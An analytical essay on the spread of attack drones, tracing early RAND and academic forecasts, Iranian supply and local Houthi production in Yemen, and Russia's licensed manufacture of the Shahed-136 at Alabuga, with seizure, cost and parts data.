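*Armed and Dangerous?*, a 2014 RAND Corporation study by Davis, McNerney and colleagues, used public databases to count more than 70 countries that had acquired drones and 23 that appeared to be developing armed ones. Eight of the 23 were working on the largest class: China, India, Iran, Russia, Taiwan, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were developing armed drones with a similar range but smaller payloads. The other twelve had only demonstrators, very small drones or "suicide drones". Many of these projects existed mainly on paper, so the count reflects interest more than ability.

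RAND expected only a few rich and technologically advanced countries to develop long-range, high-technology drones, and expected most others to find crewed aircraft or missiles a better use of their money. These drones were slow and easy to see, and air defences from the 1950s could shoot them down, so they would be most useful against insurgents with no air defence. RAND also considered an Iranian drone attack on Saudi Arabia, and judged that Saudi and American defences would probably detect and shoot down the aircraft and that any damage would be minor.

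Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann (2016) summarised their *International Security* article in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think*. Almost a dozen countries had armed drones by then. The researchers examined six settings: counterterrorism, war between states, crises and deterrence, coercive diplomacy, domestic repression, and terrorism by armed groups. They expected drones to have little effect on war and coercion because air defences can shoot them down. Surveillance drones might calm some border disputes by making surprise attacks harder. They expected larger effects inside countries, because a dictator who fears that his soldiers will refuse to fire on a crowd could use drones instead, which need far fewer loyal people to operate.

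They limited the forecast to "current-generation" drones and listed swarms, stealth and higher speed, but not low price, as developments that could overturn it. Both studies focused on whether air defences could hit a given drone, and gave less attention to a defender who can hit every drone but runs short of interceptors. RAND came closest to describing this problem when it suggested that small armed drones "could become the next IEDs", meaning cheap weapons, like roadside bombs, that do little harm individually but wear an army down in large numbers.

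### Which states sought drones

For *Droning On*, Fuhrmann and Horowitz (2017) assembled the first systematic data set on the spread of drones to test whether states acquire them because they want them or because they can. Countries facing territorial disputes or terrorism were more likely to seek drones, but these threats explained only part of the pattern. Fuhrmann told CISAC that many of the states then pursuing armed drones were dictatorships, and suggested that leaders who distrust their own military like the central control that drones give them.

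A later study, *Who's prone to drone?* (Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann, 2022), tracked the spread of armed drones from 1994 to 2019. From 1994 to 2010, a country's form of government had no significant effect on whether it pursued armed drones. From 2011 to 2019, non-democracies became significantly more likely to obtain them, which Horowitz and colleagues attributed to China's entry into the export market. China sold armed drones to Pakistan, Nigeria, Iraq, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Cipher Brief's *Next-Gen Drones* attributed the drones' popularity to low prices and a lack of restrictions.

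This finding weakens one part of the industrial argument. A country does not need its own laboratories if another country will sell it finished aircraft, although it still needs crews, bases and communications. However, the finding rests on few cases, so a handful of Chinese contracts can change the result. In early 2020, the Center for the Study of the Drone's *Unarmed and Dangerous* (2020) could confirm only 12 operators of armed drones among the 95 countries with military drones. The studies also covered only countries, so they could not test what drove Iran's transfers to Hezbollah, Hamas or the Houthis.

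### Warnings about armed groups and the 2015 open letter

Researchers who expected rapid spread usually focused on armed groups or unstable regions. *Limiting Armed Drone Proliferation* (Zenko and Kreps, 2014), a Council on Foreign Relations report, proposed limits on exports. Its foreword warned that the countries seeking armed drones were often in insecure regions, where a new weapon could be destabilising, and named Iran and Hezbollah. In 2016, Kreps and two co-authors played down the effect of drones on relations between states. The two positions are compatible, since a weapon can make local conflicts worse without changing the balance between major powers.

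By 2016 armed groups were killing people with drones. Jamestown Foundation's *Reaping the Whirlwind* cited a Hezbollah drone attack in September 2014 that killed an estimated 23 Syrian rebels, and an Islamic State drone that exploded in northern Iraq in October 2016, killing two Kurdish soldiers. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann used the Iraqi case to argue that a small drone could replace a suicide bomber for groups short of volunteers. RAND had argued two years earlier that suicide bombs were simpler and more effective than drones, and that few terrorist groups had shown any interest in drones. The Soufan Center's *IntelBrief* (2019) reported that states were training armed groups and passing on practical know-how, which was a reason to expect faster progress.

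The most widely signed warning was an open letter on autonomous weapons from AI and robotics researchers. The Future of Life Institute (2015), an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, helped to organise it in July 2015. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, reported more than 1,700 signatures from researchers in those fields and over 11,000 from other people on the day the letter was released. The total later passed 20,000.

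The letter defined autonomous weapons much as the American military does, and gave the example of armed quadcopters that hunt for people who fit a description. It argued that such weapons would be feasible within years, not decades, and that if one major power developed them, others would follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, they would need no rare or costly materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. They would then reach the black market, and through it terrorists, dictators and warlords. The letter called them "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", after the Soviet-designed rifle that became common in wars around the world because it was cheap and simple.

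The letter was an appeal for a ban, with no data behind its forecast, and its comparison with a rifle leaves out the difficulty that concerned the Gillis. A fighter can learn to use a Kalashnikov quickly, but target-recognition software needs regular updates. The signatories also expected weapons to leak from mass production onto the market. Hezbollah and Hamas instead got their drones from a patron that chose them and trained their engineers. The Conversation's *Open letter* (2015), an article presenting the letter, argued that under a ban, anyone who wanted such weapons would have to develop them alone. That helps only if developing them is hard, which is close to the Gillis' view.

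RAND disagreed with the signatories. It had concluded that only a wealthy and technologically advanced military power could make small aircraft that operate autonomously over enemy territory and find their own targets, because recognising targets was so demanding. The disagreement is about whether target recognition is more like a jet engine, which few countries can make, or a computer program, which anyone can copy.

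The letter excluded cruise missiles and drones if people choose their targets. Its forecast therefore does not cover a Shahed-136 flying to stored coordinates, and the Shahed's spread alone cannot confirm the letter's comparison of autonomous weapons with the Kalashnikov.

### Why the Reaper became the model

Researchers mostly had the Reaper and Predator in mind because governments were arguing about those drones. American strikes had made them famous, and Washington had to decide whether to sell them. The main export rules came from the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states. Lawfare's *The Foreign Policy Essay* noted that the regime was designed to restrict the means of delivering nuclear weapons. Drones were added to it. Its strictest category covers aircraft with a long range and a large payload, which directed attention to big drones. As late as 2018,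 according to Center for Public Integrity's *The world may soon be awash in advanced lethal drones*, a RAND study ordered by Congress dealt with the spread of drones large enough to carry nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

RAND counted an aircraft as a drone only if it was designed to return, so it treated one-way attack drones as a kind of cruise missile and largely set them aside. It did note that a short-range drone like Iran's Ababil, which normally has to stay near its ground station, could fly one way as an automated long-range cruise missile, and that satellite navigation made this easier. It also pointed out that such a weapon needed none of the technology that made the Predator special.

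The record up to 2014 gave little reason to pursue drone attacks. According to RAND, all of Hezbollah's attempts to attack Israel with drones had failed. In the latest, in April 2013, an Israeli F-16 shot down a drone that Hezbollah denied sending. RAND added that Israel was unusually alert and that a less watchful country might be worse at stopping such attacks.

Armed groups were also harder to count than air forces. Eurasia Review's *Off The Shelf* criticized scholars for either neglecting commercial drones or lumping them together with military ones. Counting only military-grade drones left three armed groups, Hezbollah, Hamas and the Houthis, all supplied by Iran. To scholars studying the balance of power between states, three groups with one supplier looked like a special case.

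### Predictions that later events can test

The wars in Yemen and Ukraine have since put most of these forecasts to the test.

1. **Speed.** Weapons that cost little and require little reorganisation will spread faster than expensive, demanding ones, and flexible organisations will adopt them first (adoption-capacity theory).
2. **Producers.** Only the richest and most advanced states will field drones that can affect the balance of power, as the Gillis wrote in The Diplomat.
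3. **Buyers.** Non-democracies will be more likely than democracies to obtain armed drones while China is exporting them (Horowitz and colleagues).
4. **Wars between states.** Drones will have little effect until they gain stealth, speed or the ability to swarm (Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann). An Iranian drone attack on Saudi Arabia would probably fail (Davis and colleagues).
5. **Armed groups.** They will do better with mortars and car bombs, according to Gilli and Gilli. Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected some to use small drones in place of suicide bombers.
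6. **Autonomous weapons.** Major powers will mass-produce them, and they will then reach armed groups through the black market, according to the open letter. RAND expected that only wealthy, advanced militaries would be able to make small aircraft that find their own targets.

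## 2015 to 2021: the Houthis move from deliveries to local production

When the Houthis took Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in September 2014, their most advanced weapons were rocket-propelled grenades and a limited stock of anti-tank missiles. By mid-2018 they were moulding their own drone frames and flying a new type with an estimated range of 1,500 kilometres. Hezbollah had taken ten years to go from one working drone to regular armed use. Most of the evidence for the Houthis' progress comes from crashed drones and intercepted cargo, so its reliability depends on how much investigators can learn from serial numbers and seized crates.

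### Sana'a and the captured arsenal

The Houthis, a movement of Zaydi Shia Muslims from Yemen's far north, first fought the government in 2004. Well-informed Yemenis told The Century Foundation that Hezbollah's leader, Hassan Nasrallah, decided after that first round of fighting to train and arm them. At the time, Iran was still dividing its support among Yemeni politicians, businessmen and southern separatists.

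The Century Foundation's *From Smugglers to Supply Chains*, a 2026 study of how the Houthis obtain weapons, says Hezbollah began advising them around 2006. Few arms arrived at first, partly because Yemen already had so many. In January 2013 American and Yemeni forces stopped a ship, the *Jihan 1*, carrying rockets, portable anti-aircraft missiles and explosives. Its crew told UN investigators that they had sailed from Iran.

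When the Houthis took the capital, they gained the Yemeni army's rockets and Scud ballistic missiles, along with many of the soldiers trained to use them. Iranian cargo planes and ships reportedly brought more weapons. In March 2015 a coalition led by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates began bombing the Houthis and restricted access to their ports and airspace, and in April the UN Security Council imposed an arms embargo on them. The captured long-range missiles had probably run out by mid-2017. Most of the weapon types the Houthis now use were not in Yemen before the war, so the captured arsenal gave them time and experienced missile crews but does not explain how they got drones.

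### The Qasef-1 and the Patriot radars

The Qasef-1, a small propeller aircraft with a range of about 200 kilometres, was the first Houthi attack drone to draw wide attention. From 2016 the Houthis flew it into the radars of the coalition's Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and cannot aim without radar. Emirati officers told Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces captured weapons, that the Houthis programmed the drones with the batteries' coordinates and then fired missiles while the radar was out of action. These early drones carried no explosives. They also could not find targets themselves, but a deployed radar stays in one place long enough to be hit using preset coordinates.

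In February 2017 the Houthis displayed four drone types, including the Qasef-1, and claimed to have designed and built them. Conflict Armament Research's *Iranian Technology Transfers to Yemen* (2017) rejected the claim for the Qasef-1. The group's investigators had examined seven Qasef-1s held by Emirati forces. Six came from a truck that Emirati forces stopped in Marib, in central Yemen, on 27 November 2016. The seventh had crashed near Aden airport eleven days earlier.

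The airframes closely matched the Ababil-T, an Iranian one-way attack drone, and their serial numbers had the same prefix as Iranian-made Ababils. One drone from the truck had a serial number ending in 38 and the Aden wreck's ended in 39, so they almost certainly came off the same production line. All seven contained the same model of gyroscope, an instrument that senses the aircraft's tilt, with serial numbers between 1233 and 2218. Islamic State had displayed another gyroscope of this model, numbered 2301, from an Iranian Ababil-3 surveillance drone that it took from an Iranian-backed force in Iraq.

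The gyroscope from Iraq is particularly useful evidence. The Emirates were fighting the Houthis, supplied the captured drones and later helped to fund some of Conflict Armament Research's work, so a sceptic could doubt where the drones were found. Islamic State's gyroscope came from the same series, and the group, though an enemy of Iran, had no part in the Emirati investigation.

### What wreckage can prove

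Investigators combine several kinds of evidence. A drone's design shows whose drawings the builder followed, and its workmanship can show whether it was made in a factory or a workshop. Investigators use serial numbers to link one wreck to another. If a manufacturer has kept sales records, they can follow a part from buyer to buyer.

Tracing parts from manufacturer to buyer often fails. The Chinese maker of the Qasef-1's engine told Conflict Armament Research that dealers and online shops sold its products, that it did not record every buyer, and that the engine might be a counterfeit. A European chipmaker confirmed that one component was genuine and had shipped in late 2009, but had no record of the recipient.

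Investigators had more success with the engine of a Sammad, a longer-range Houthi drone that Emirati forces captured in June 2018. Someone had ground off the serial number, but the UN Panel of Experts, which monitors the arms embargo, recovered it. Conflict Armament Research's *Evolution of UAVs employed by Houthi forces in Yemen* reports the Panel's finding that the German manufacturer had sold the engine to a firm in Athens in June 2015, in a batch of 21, and that the batch had then gone to a company in Iran, in breach of German law.

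Tracing a weapon all the way to Iran does not identify who sent it to Yemen. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2018) found that drones and missile parts of Iranian origin had entered the country after the embargo began. It declared Iran in non-compliance because Iran "failed to take the necessary measures to prevent" the supply, a weaker charge than having ordered it. Shephard Media's *UN report says Iran violated Yemen arms embargo* reported that the experts could not identify the supplier of the missiles.

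According to Rappler, Iran told the Panel that the missiles were Yemeni Scuds that the Houthis had upgraded themselves. Rappler also reported that the debris included Japanese power converters and parts with Cyrillic markings. A part's country of manufacture is weak evidence of who supplied the weapon, and this is also a problem for any count of seized parts by country.

### 2018: home-made frames and the Sammad

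On 18 April 2018 Emirati forces captured a Qasef-1 on Yemen's west coast. Its engine and most of its electronics matched those of the earlier drones, but its frame combined factory-made pieces with crudely moulded fibreglass, and the tail had a handwritten number 28. Conflict Armament Research suspected that the Houthis had made the frame themselves. That month, Houthi media showed the group's president touring a workshop where men were making fibreglass moulds for drones. Around 2020 UN investigators began to find drones, missiles and landmines whose poor finish suggested they had been assembled in Yemen.

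How much the Houthis were making is less certain. ACLED's *Six Houthi drone warfare strategies* (2024) dates "large-scale drone production" to about 2018. Conflict Armament Research, quoted in Al Arabiya English's *Yemen's Houthis making more lethal drones with Iranian components* (2020), said only that the group appeared to be making some parts of at least one type of drone. Satellite measurements of night-time light suggest that large-scale production came later. The Century Foundation's researchers studied six sites in northern Yemen that were probably weapons workshops or stores. Light there was low and steady in 2018, began to rise in 2020, and rose most sharply between 2023 and 2025. The light shows activity of some kind, and the researchers inferred from seizures and interviews that it was weapons work.

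The Houthis made the airframe first because it is the largest part of a drone and the hardest to smuggle. They kept importing the small electronic parts. A camera and processor for autonomous targeting would be among those parts, so their success in making airframes is weak evidence that they could develop such a system, though they would have aircraft to put one in.

The Sammad appeared in mid-2018 with a larger warhead and a more powerful engine than the Qasef-1. Its estimated range of 1,500 kilometres put Saudi and Emirati cities within reach. Unusually, observers saw the Sammad-1 and Sammad-2 in Yemen before anywhere else in Iran's network, and only later at parades by Iraqi militias. Arms experts told The Century Foundation they believe the design is Iranian. The order of appearance would also fit a Houthi design that spread outwards, but the engine was traced through Iran and every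 other major Houthi drone and missile has an Iranian counterpart, which makes an Iranian design more likely. If so, Iran was using Yemen to test a design before giving it to others.

Before October 2023 the Houthis had fired more than 1,000 rockets and missiles and carried out more than 350 drone attacks on their Yemeni and regional enemies. In one of the deadlier drone attacks, in January 2019, a Qasef exploded over a Yemeni government parade and reportedly killed six people. The Century Foundation says the cross-border attacks helped push Saudi Arabia and the Emirates to look for a way out of the war, which reached a truce in 2022. Drones account for only part of that effect, because missiles and rockets outnumbered drone attacks by almost three to one. The Gillis had predicted that armed groups would get better value from mortars and car bombs, but neither could have reached Riyadh.

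### Seized cargo, 2015 to 2025

The Century Foundation built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 land and sea seizures of cargo bound for the Houthis. The items range from rifle ammunition to precision machine tools.

| Period | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2015–18 | Items of Iranian origin, out of 40 | 37.5% |
| 2015–18 | Items of Chinese origin, out of 40 | 5% |
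| By 2020 | Seizures of parts and raw materials | About 35% |
| 2021–25 | Items of Iranian origin | 21% |
| 2021–25 | Items of Chinese origin | 35% |
| 2024 | Complete Iranian weapons | Under 14% |
| 2024–25 | Items for making weapons | Over 80% |

The Century Foundation's *Beyond the Axis* reports that complete Iranian weapons fell from 37.5 per cent of seized items in the first year of the war to less than 14 per cent in 2024. The foundation's earlier study, however, gives 37.5 per cent as the share of all items between 2015 and 2018 that were of Iranian origin, which would be exactly 15 of the 40 items. The later report has therefore probably misdescribed the figure, and if so, it compares two different measures. The researchers also could not determine the origin of around 30 per cent of the early items.

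Even without that comparison, the seizures indicate a shift from weapons to parts. Parts and raw materials rose from about a third of seizures in 2020 to more than four-fifths of seized items in 2024 and 2025, and differences in wording are unlikely to explain a rise that large. But most of those materials in 2020 were for landmines, so the increase does not measure drone production alone.

The database also breaks down the parts of the Qasef-2K, a later version of the Qasef-1, by country of origin. About 60 per cent of the intercepted components and materials for it came from China and around 15 per cent from Iran, with smaller shares from India, South Korea, Switzerland, Britain and elsewhere. The breakdown covers only imported parts, so it leaves out anything the Houthis made themselves. It also excludes the drone's Iranian design and does not weight parts by importance, so a Chinese propeller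 might count as much as an Iranian guidance unit.

### What seizures cannot show

The Century Foundation estimates that authorities catch perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of the arms entering Yemen, so seizures are only a small sample of the traffic. It bases this estimate on seizure rates for guns and drugs elsewhere, and on a comparison of captured drone engines with the number of drones the Houthis are known to have launched. The true rate could be well outside that range.

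The sample is also not random, because American-led patrols concentrate on boats leaving Iran, which probably inflates Iran's share of what they find. In 2025, after American sanctions and Israeli air strikes on Houthi ports, container ships diverted to Aden, which the Yemeni government controls, and officials there seized dozens of shipments of drone parts and machinery. Some of the recent jump in seized parts therefore comes from cargo passing through a port where officials could search it.

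Ballistic missiles show how much the patrols can miss. The Houthis have fired hundreds, but the authorities have seized only five missile motors, all in one shipment in January 2024. None was for the longer-range solid-fuel missiles, even though those motors are large, heavy and hard to make in Yemen. A low share of complete Iranian weapons among seizures could mean that Iran sends fewer of them, or that it sends them by routes nobody searches.

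Other evidence suggests that the Houthis still need Iran for the most complex weapons. In June 2025 Yemeni forces stopped a boat carrying the largest documented Iranian arms shipment to the group, including anti-ship cruise missiles, parts for anti-aircraft missiles and more than a hundred drone engines. In *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* (AlTaher, 2026), experts still describe new drones and missiles from Iran. The Houthis can build a good part of their simpler drones, but they make only some missile components and depend on Iran for designs, guidance and critical parts.

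### Abqaiq, September 2019

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Khurais oilfield and its Abqaiq oil processing plant, the largest in the world. The attack temporarily halved Saudi oil production. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran, which denied involvement.

The weapons make the Houthi claim to have attacked Abqaiq hard to accept. Abqaiq is more than 1,100 kilometres from Houthi territory, and the Saudis displayed wreckage of the Shahed-131, which most analysts credit with a range of about 900 kilometres. The Washington Institute's *UN Exposes Houthi Reliance on Iranian Weapons* noted that the cruise missile used, the Quds-1, could not have reached Abqaiq from Yemen either, and that most experts thought it too complex for the Houthis to build. Another Quds-1, from a boat seized in the Arabian Sea, had a Farsi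 label recording a test at an Iranian facility in February 2019. The Houthis did have a drone with enough range, the Sammad, but the Saudis did not display wreckage of one.

It is less clear who launched the attack. The UN Panel's report on 2019 did not go as far as blaming Iran, according to The Iran Primer's *U.N. Report*. The Century Foundation notes that the Shahed-131 was also used in a May 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, which the Houthis claimed too, and that later reporting traced at least one of the two attacks to Iraq. The evidence indicates that the weapons used in September were Iranian and were probably launched from outside Yemen, possibly from Iran or Iraq.

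Abqaiq is therefore poor evidence of what the Houthis could do in 2019, but better evidence of what states could do. RAND's 2014 forecast that an Iranian drone attack on Saudi Arabia would probably fail was wrong whether the attack was launched from Iran or Iraq, although cruise missiles did some of the damage. The Houthis' claim that they carried out the attack also helped Iran deny responsibility.

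### When the Houthis received the Shahed

According to CSIS's reference page on the Shahed family, the Houthis first used this type of drone in 2019. The Century Foundation says observers first documented the Shahed-136 in Houthi hands in January 2021 and that no conclusive evidence shows the group has ever used it.

Most of the disagreement over dates comes from treating the Shahed-131 and the Shahed-136 as one drone. The safest chronology is that someone used the smaller Shahed-131 against Saudi Arabia in 2019 and the Houthis had the Shahed-136 by January 2021. The Houthis are linked to the 2019 attacks by their own claim of responsibility, which the evidence on range and launch sites undermines. No date for their first use of either model is proven. Their own record is with the Qasef and the Sammad, which are easier to assemble.

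### Why the Houthis moved so fast

How quickly the Houthis moved to local production depends partly on the starting date. They were making drone frames less than four years after seizing the capital, but about twelve years after Hezbollah's advisers arrived around 2006. By the time they had territory and a war to fight, the Houthis had commanders who had trained in Lebanon and Iran, and teachers who had already solved the same problems in their own countries.

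Advisers are probably the most important cause, but the hardest to measure. Yemeni politicians claim that more than 1,500 foreign advisers work with the Houthis, while a former senior American officer suggested "dozens". No force has captured a senior Iranian or Lebanese operative entering or leaving Yemen during the war. The designs are firmer evidence of outside help, since a group working alone would be unlikely to produce major weapons that all have Iranian counterparts.

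Territory mattered more than ports to Houthi drone production, because it gave the Houthis space for workshops and a population from which to recruit engineers. Iran could deliver openly for a few months after September 2014, but the coalition then controlled access to the Red Sea ports and stopped container ships from using them between 2017 and 2023. Local production began during those years. Yemeni officers say efforts to stop smuggling were most effective from 2018 to 2020, so the Houthis began making frames when frames were hardest to import. Iran's allies in Lebanon and Gaza also learned to produce locally once deliveries came under threat.

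The Houthis had a motive to build long-range drones because they had no air force and could not otherwise reach the bases from which their enemies were bombing them. Many armed groups have had the same motive without building such drones, so need alone cannot explain why the Houthis did.

Chinese parts rose from 5 per cent of seized items between 2015 and 2018, when the Houthis were learning, to 35 per cent between 2021 and 2025, when they were expanding. The first Qasefs had Chinese engines, but Iran fitted them on its production line before delivery. Cheap commercial parts probably explain how the Houthis kept building in quantity, while Iranian designs and Lebanese and Iranian teachers explain how they started. An armed group with the same access to Chinese suppliers but no patron would lack the designs and training that the Houthis received first.

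## 2022 and 2023: Russia buys the Shahed, then makes it

Russia received its first Iranian attack drones in mid-August 2022, and by April 2023 a Russian factory was supplying them to the army. The Houthis had needed almost four years after taking Sana'a to start making drone frames. Although Russia had far more money and industry than the Houthis, it still agreed to pay Iran $1.75 billion to learn how to make the drones, which are slow and propeller-driven.

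### Why an arms exporter bought drones from Iran

For decades the weapons had gone the other way. Moscow sold Iran tanks, aircraft and missiles from 1989 onwards, according to C4ADS's *Airborne Axis* (2025), a study of the drone deal by an American nonprofit that researches conflict and security. Russia also made long-range missiles of its own. But its military thought of drones mainly as a means of reconnaissance and put its money into missiles instead, argues McAuliffe, in *Russia's drone pipeline*. (McAuliffe was formerly the CIA's assistant director for weapons and counter-proliferation.)

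By the summer of 2022 Russia was using up its precision missiles and had no cheap long-range drone to replace them. Iran had one in production and, as The Washington Post noted, was among the few countries willing to sell Russia weapons. Years of sanctions had also left Iran short of money.

Russia could use the Shahed-136 almost at once because it was already firing cruise missiles at fixed targets, and the drone needs the same kind of coordinates. Adoption-capacity theory predicts fast adoption in such a case. It is more surprising that Iran, a mid-tier state under sanctions, sold a great power a design that Russia lacked. Gilli and Gilli had expected only the richest and most advanced countries to field drones that mattered to the balance of power.

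### From the first shipment to a Russian factory

On 13 September 2022, about a month after the first shipment, Ukrainian forces recovered the wreckage of a Shahed-136 near Kupiansk, in north-eastern Ukraine. Iran had made the drone, but it carried the Russian name Geran-2 and the series letter M, according to CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran*. In November Iran admitted supplying drones but said it had sent them before the war.

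In November 2022 Russia moved from buying Iranian drones to buying the ability to make them. Engineers from Alabuga, an industrial zone in the Russian republic of Tatarstan some 1,000 kilometres east of the Ukrainian border, toured Iranian drone plants from 5 to 14 November and reached an initial agreement, according to C4ADS. Several analysts instead date the $1.75 billion contract to early 2023. Both dates are probably right, since the two sides signed several further agreements between January and July 2023.

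The zone had opened in 2006 to attract Western companies, which left after the invasion. *A Closer Look at the Yelabuga UAV Factory* (Bermudez, Cha and Jun, 2026) lists its other advantages: a rail link, a nearby technical college, and two large buildings already under construction for another purpose. Iranian officials who visited on 5 January 2023 saw an "empty site", according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *Is Iran Contributing to Russian Drone Manufacturing in Yelabuga?* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2023). The site probably lacked machinery rather than buildings, because Euromaidan Press (2025) reports that builders had finished the production halls in December.

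Alabuga delivered its first drones in April 2023. In July, Conflict Armament Research, the British group that had traced the Houthis' Qasefs, examined two downed drones and concluded that Russia was now producing its own version of the Shahed. Alabuga's drones carried the Cyrillic letter Ы, and those made in Izhevsk carried К. Kupol, a subsidiary of the state-owned arms company Almaz-Antey, had opened a parallel production line in Izhevsk during 2023.

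### What the leaked documents describe

Most public knowledge of the deal comes from two leaks. In August 2023 The Washington Post reported on internal Alabuga documents from the previous winter and spring, leaked by someone who worked on the project and opposed the war. Researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington group led by the former UN weapons inspector David Albright, reviewed the documents for the newspaper and thought they appeared authentic. In February 2024 a hacking group called Prana Network published files from Sahara Thunder, the Iranian company that acted as middleman. C4ADS could not establish who was behind the hack and does not vouch for the files.

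The main terms match across the leaks, which makes a forgery unlikely. American officials also confirmed details of the hacked contract to The Wall Street Journal, according to Ukrinform's *Russia plans to produce 6,000 Shaheds annually at Tatarstan plant*.

The Washington Post called the arrangement a franchise. Alabuga was to supply the army with 6,000 drones by September 2025, in three stages:

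1. Iran would send about 600 disassembled drones for Alabuga to put back together.
2. Alabuga would make about 1,300 airframes and fit them with Iranian engines and electronics.
3. Alabuga would make more than 4,000 drones with little Iranian help.

Iran would also hand over blueprints, equipment and software source code, and provide 600,000 hours of training, half of it in Iran. C4ADS gives the target as 2,400 drones a year, with at least 90 per cent of production in Russia. Ukrinform's figure of 6,000 a year is probably a misreading, since 2,400 a year for two and a half years is exactly 6,000. Russia hoped to make up to 10,000 a year once it had all the technology, according to hacked files described by Defense One (2024).

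Like the Houthis, Alabuga began with the airframe, but it did so because Russian and Belarusian firms could supply most of the materials.

### A bad start and an early finish

The first months went badly. About a quarter of the drones Iran shipped to Alabuga arrived damaged, though Russian military aircraft had carried them, so the damage may not have been Iran's fault. Staff lacked the skill and spare parts to repair them. Iran was slow to provide technical documents, and by February 2023 the project was 37 days behind. When technicians suggested taking apart a Shahed that the Defence Ministry already owned, managers refused, fearing the ministry would see it as an admission of failure. According to the newspaper's source, senior staff spent a week photographing workers who were pretending to assemble drones.

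In August 2023 Albright's institute judged that Alabuga had made airframes for no more than about 300 drones and was unlikely to deliver 6,000 on time. A year later the institute reported that Alabuga had delivered the 6,000 about a year early.

In *Alabuga's Production Rate of Shahed 136 Drones*, Albright, Anokhin and Faragasso (2024) estimated the plant's output from Ukrainian counts of Russian launches. Russia had launched about 4,000 Shaheds by the end of 2023. They subtracted the 1,100 launched before Alabuga began deliveries and the 600 that Iran had sent as kits. That left 2,300 drones with Russian airframes in nine months, or 256 a month, against a planned 148. By the end of August 2024, Alabuga's total, including the Iranian kits, had reached about 6,400.

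This method counts every drone launched after April 2023 as Alabuga's, including those made in Izhevsk, so it measures Russia's total output better than Alabuga's. It also leaves out drones in storage and may include some decoys. But even if Izhevsk had made 1,000 of the drones counted, Alabuga would have reached 6,000 only a month or two later at the rate Russia was launching them that autumn.

Albright's team had better information in 2023 than outsiders usually get about a weapons programme, but it still underestimated how fast production would grow. The documents recorded startup problems. Alabuga then bought more parts from China and contracted work out to other Russian companies, which the 2024 study gives as the likely reasons for the increase. Albright had correctly told The Washington Post that Russia had a credible way to move from attacks with tens of drones to attacks with hundreds.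 By 2025 Alabuga was making more than 5,500 drones a month, according to Ukrainian intelligence.

### Workers

Alabuga planned three shifts a day of 810 people each and struggled to fill them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024) described the worker shortage as an early, existential challenge. It cited a December 2022 letter in which a senior manager told the personnel department that many of Alabuga's drone projects lacked the necessary staff.

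Managers raised pay, to ten times the Russian median for some key workers, and confiscated passports to stop skilled employees from leaving the country. Students at the local technical college had to work in the factory as part of their course, and advertisements offered women aged 16 to 22 a starting wage of $550 a month. Later the zone also recruited foreign students. In November 2025 Ukrainian intelligence said that Moscow planned to bring in 12,000 North Koreans. Bermudez and colleagues estimate from satellite images that the finished housing could hold about 20,000 workers.

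About 200 employees and 100 students had trained in Iran by the end of spring 2023. Central Asian labourers also went as interpreters, because they spoke a language close to Farsi. If Iran provided all 600,000 hours of training and Alabuga shared them equally among the 2,430 people it planned to employ, each would receive about 250 hours, or six weeks of full-time work. That is probably enough for routine factory work, but not to train the specialists the documents say were lacking, for example in electronic warfare systems. Russia could divide the work into simple tasks and hire teenagers to do them, whereas an armed group needs a few engineers who can do almost everything.

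### What each drone cost

Published prices for the same drone differ by a factor of more than ten. The War Zone's *What Does A Shahed-136 Really Cost?* reports several figures from the hacked files, including Iran's opening demand. *Russia built a massive drone factory to pump out Iranian-designed drones*, an August 2025 CNN report by Cotovio, Vandoorne and colleagues, quotes a Ukrainian intelligence source on what Russia paid per drone in 2022 and 2025. The lowest figure in the table comes from CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*.

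| Price per drone | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $375,000 | Iran's opening demand | The War Zone |
| $290,000 | Agreed price in an order of 2,000 | C4ADS |
| about $200,000 | Average that Russia paid in 2022 | Cotovio and colleagues |
| $193,000 | Agreed price in an order of 6,000 | C4ADS |
| $165,500 | Cost with the factory and licence spread over the production run | The War Zone |
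| about $70,000 | Russian-made drone in 2025 | Cotovio and colleagues |
| $48,800 | Projected cost once Russia made nearly everything | The War Zone |
| $35,000 | Working assumption for a Russian-made drone | CSIS |

*Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025) treats the gap between the $200,000 import price and the $35,000 estimate as the saving from home production, but the two figures measure different things. C4ADS thinks the import price probably also covered training, licences and other services. It notes that Iran has put its own production cost at $30,000 to $50,000, so much of what Russia paid in 2022 was for know-how or profit.

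The $35,000 figure is a midpoint that CSIS took from outside estimates, not a number from Russian accounts. CSIS's explanation, quoted in Phenomenal World (2026), lists estimates from $20,000 to $80,000, one of them based on an inspection of the parts in a captured drone. The endpoints CSIS used were apparently $20,000 and the $50,000 that Forbes Ukraine uses. The lowest estimates look doubtful, because the German engine that Iran copied sells for $12,000 to $17,000. An analyst also told the Kyiv Independent that Russia works hard to hide what its weapons cost.

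The Ukrainian figures are the fairest comparison because one agency produced both. They suggest that the price fell by about two-thirds. The saving for a comparable drone may be larger, since by 2025 the drone had a larger warhead and better communications. A new weapon's early price is a poor guide to its later price, because the first buyer also pays to build the factory.

### Which Iranian parts Russia replaced

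| Part | Iranian-made drone | Russian-made drones | Apparent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airframe | Fibreglass and carbon fibre with a honeycomb core | Foam core at Izhevsk | Less reliance on foreign materials, and possibly a weaker radar echo |
| Engine | Iranian copy of a German design | Chinese copies of the same design at Izhevsk, and later Russian-made engines at Alabuga | Protection against losing a supplier |
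| Satellite receiver | Iranian | Russian at Izhevsk, and Chinese at Alabuga once the Iranian stock ran out | Supply at first, then resistance to jamming |
| Flight controller | Iranian | Simpler Russian unit at Izhevsk | Less reliance on foreign parts |
| Warhead | Iranian | Several Russian types | Russian firms already knew how to make them |

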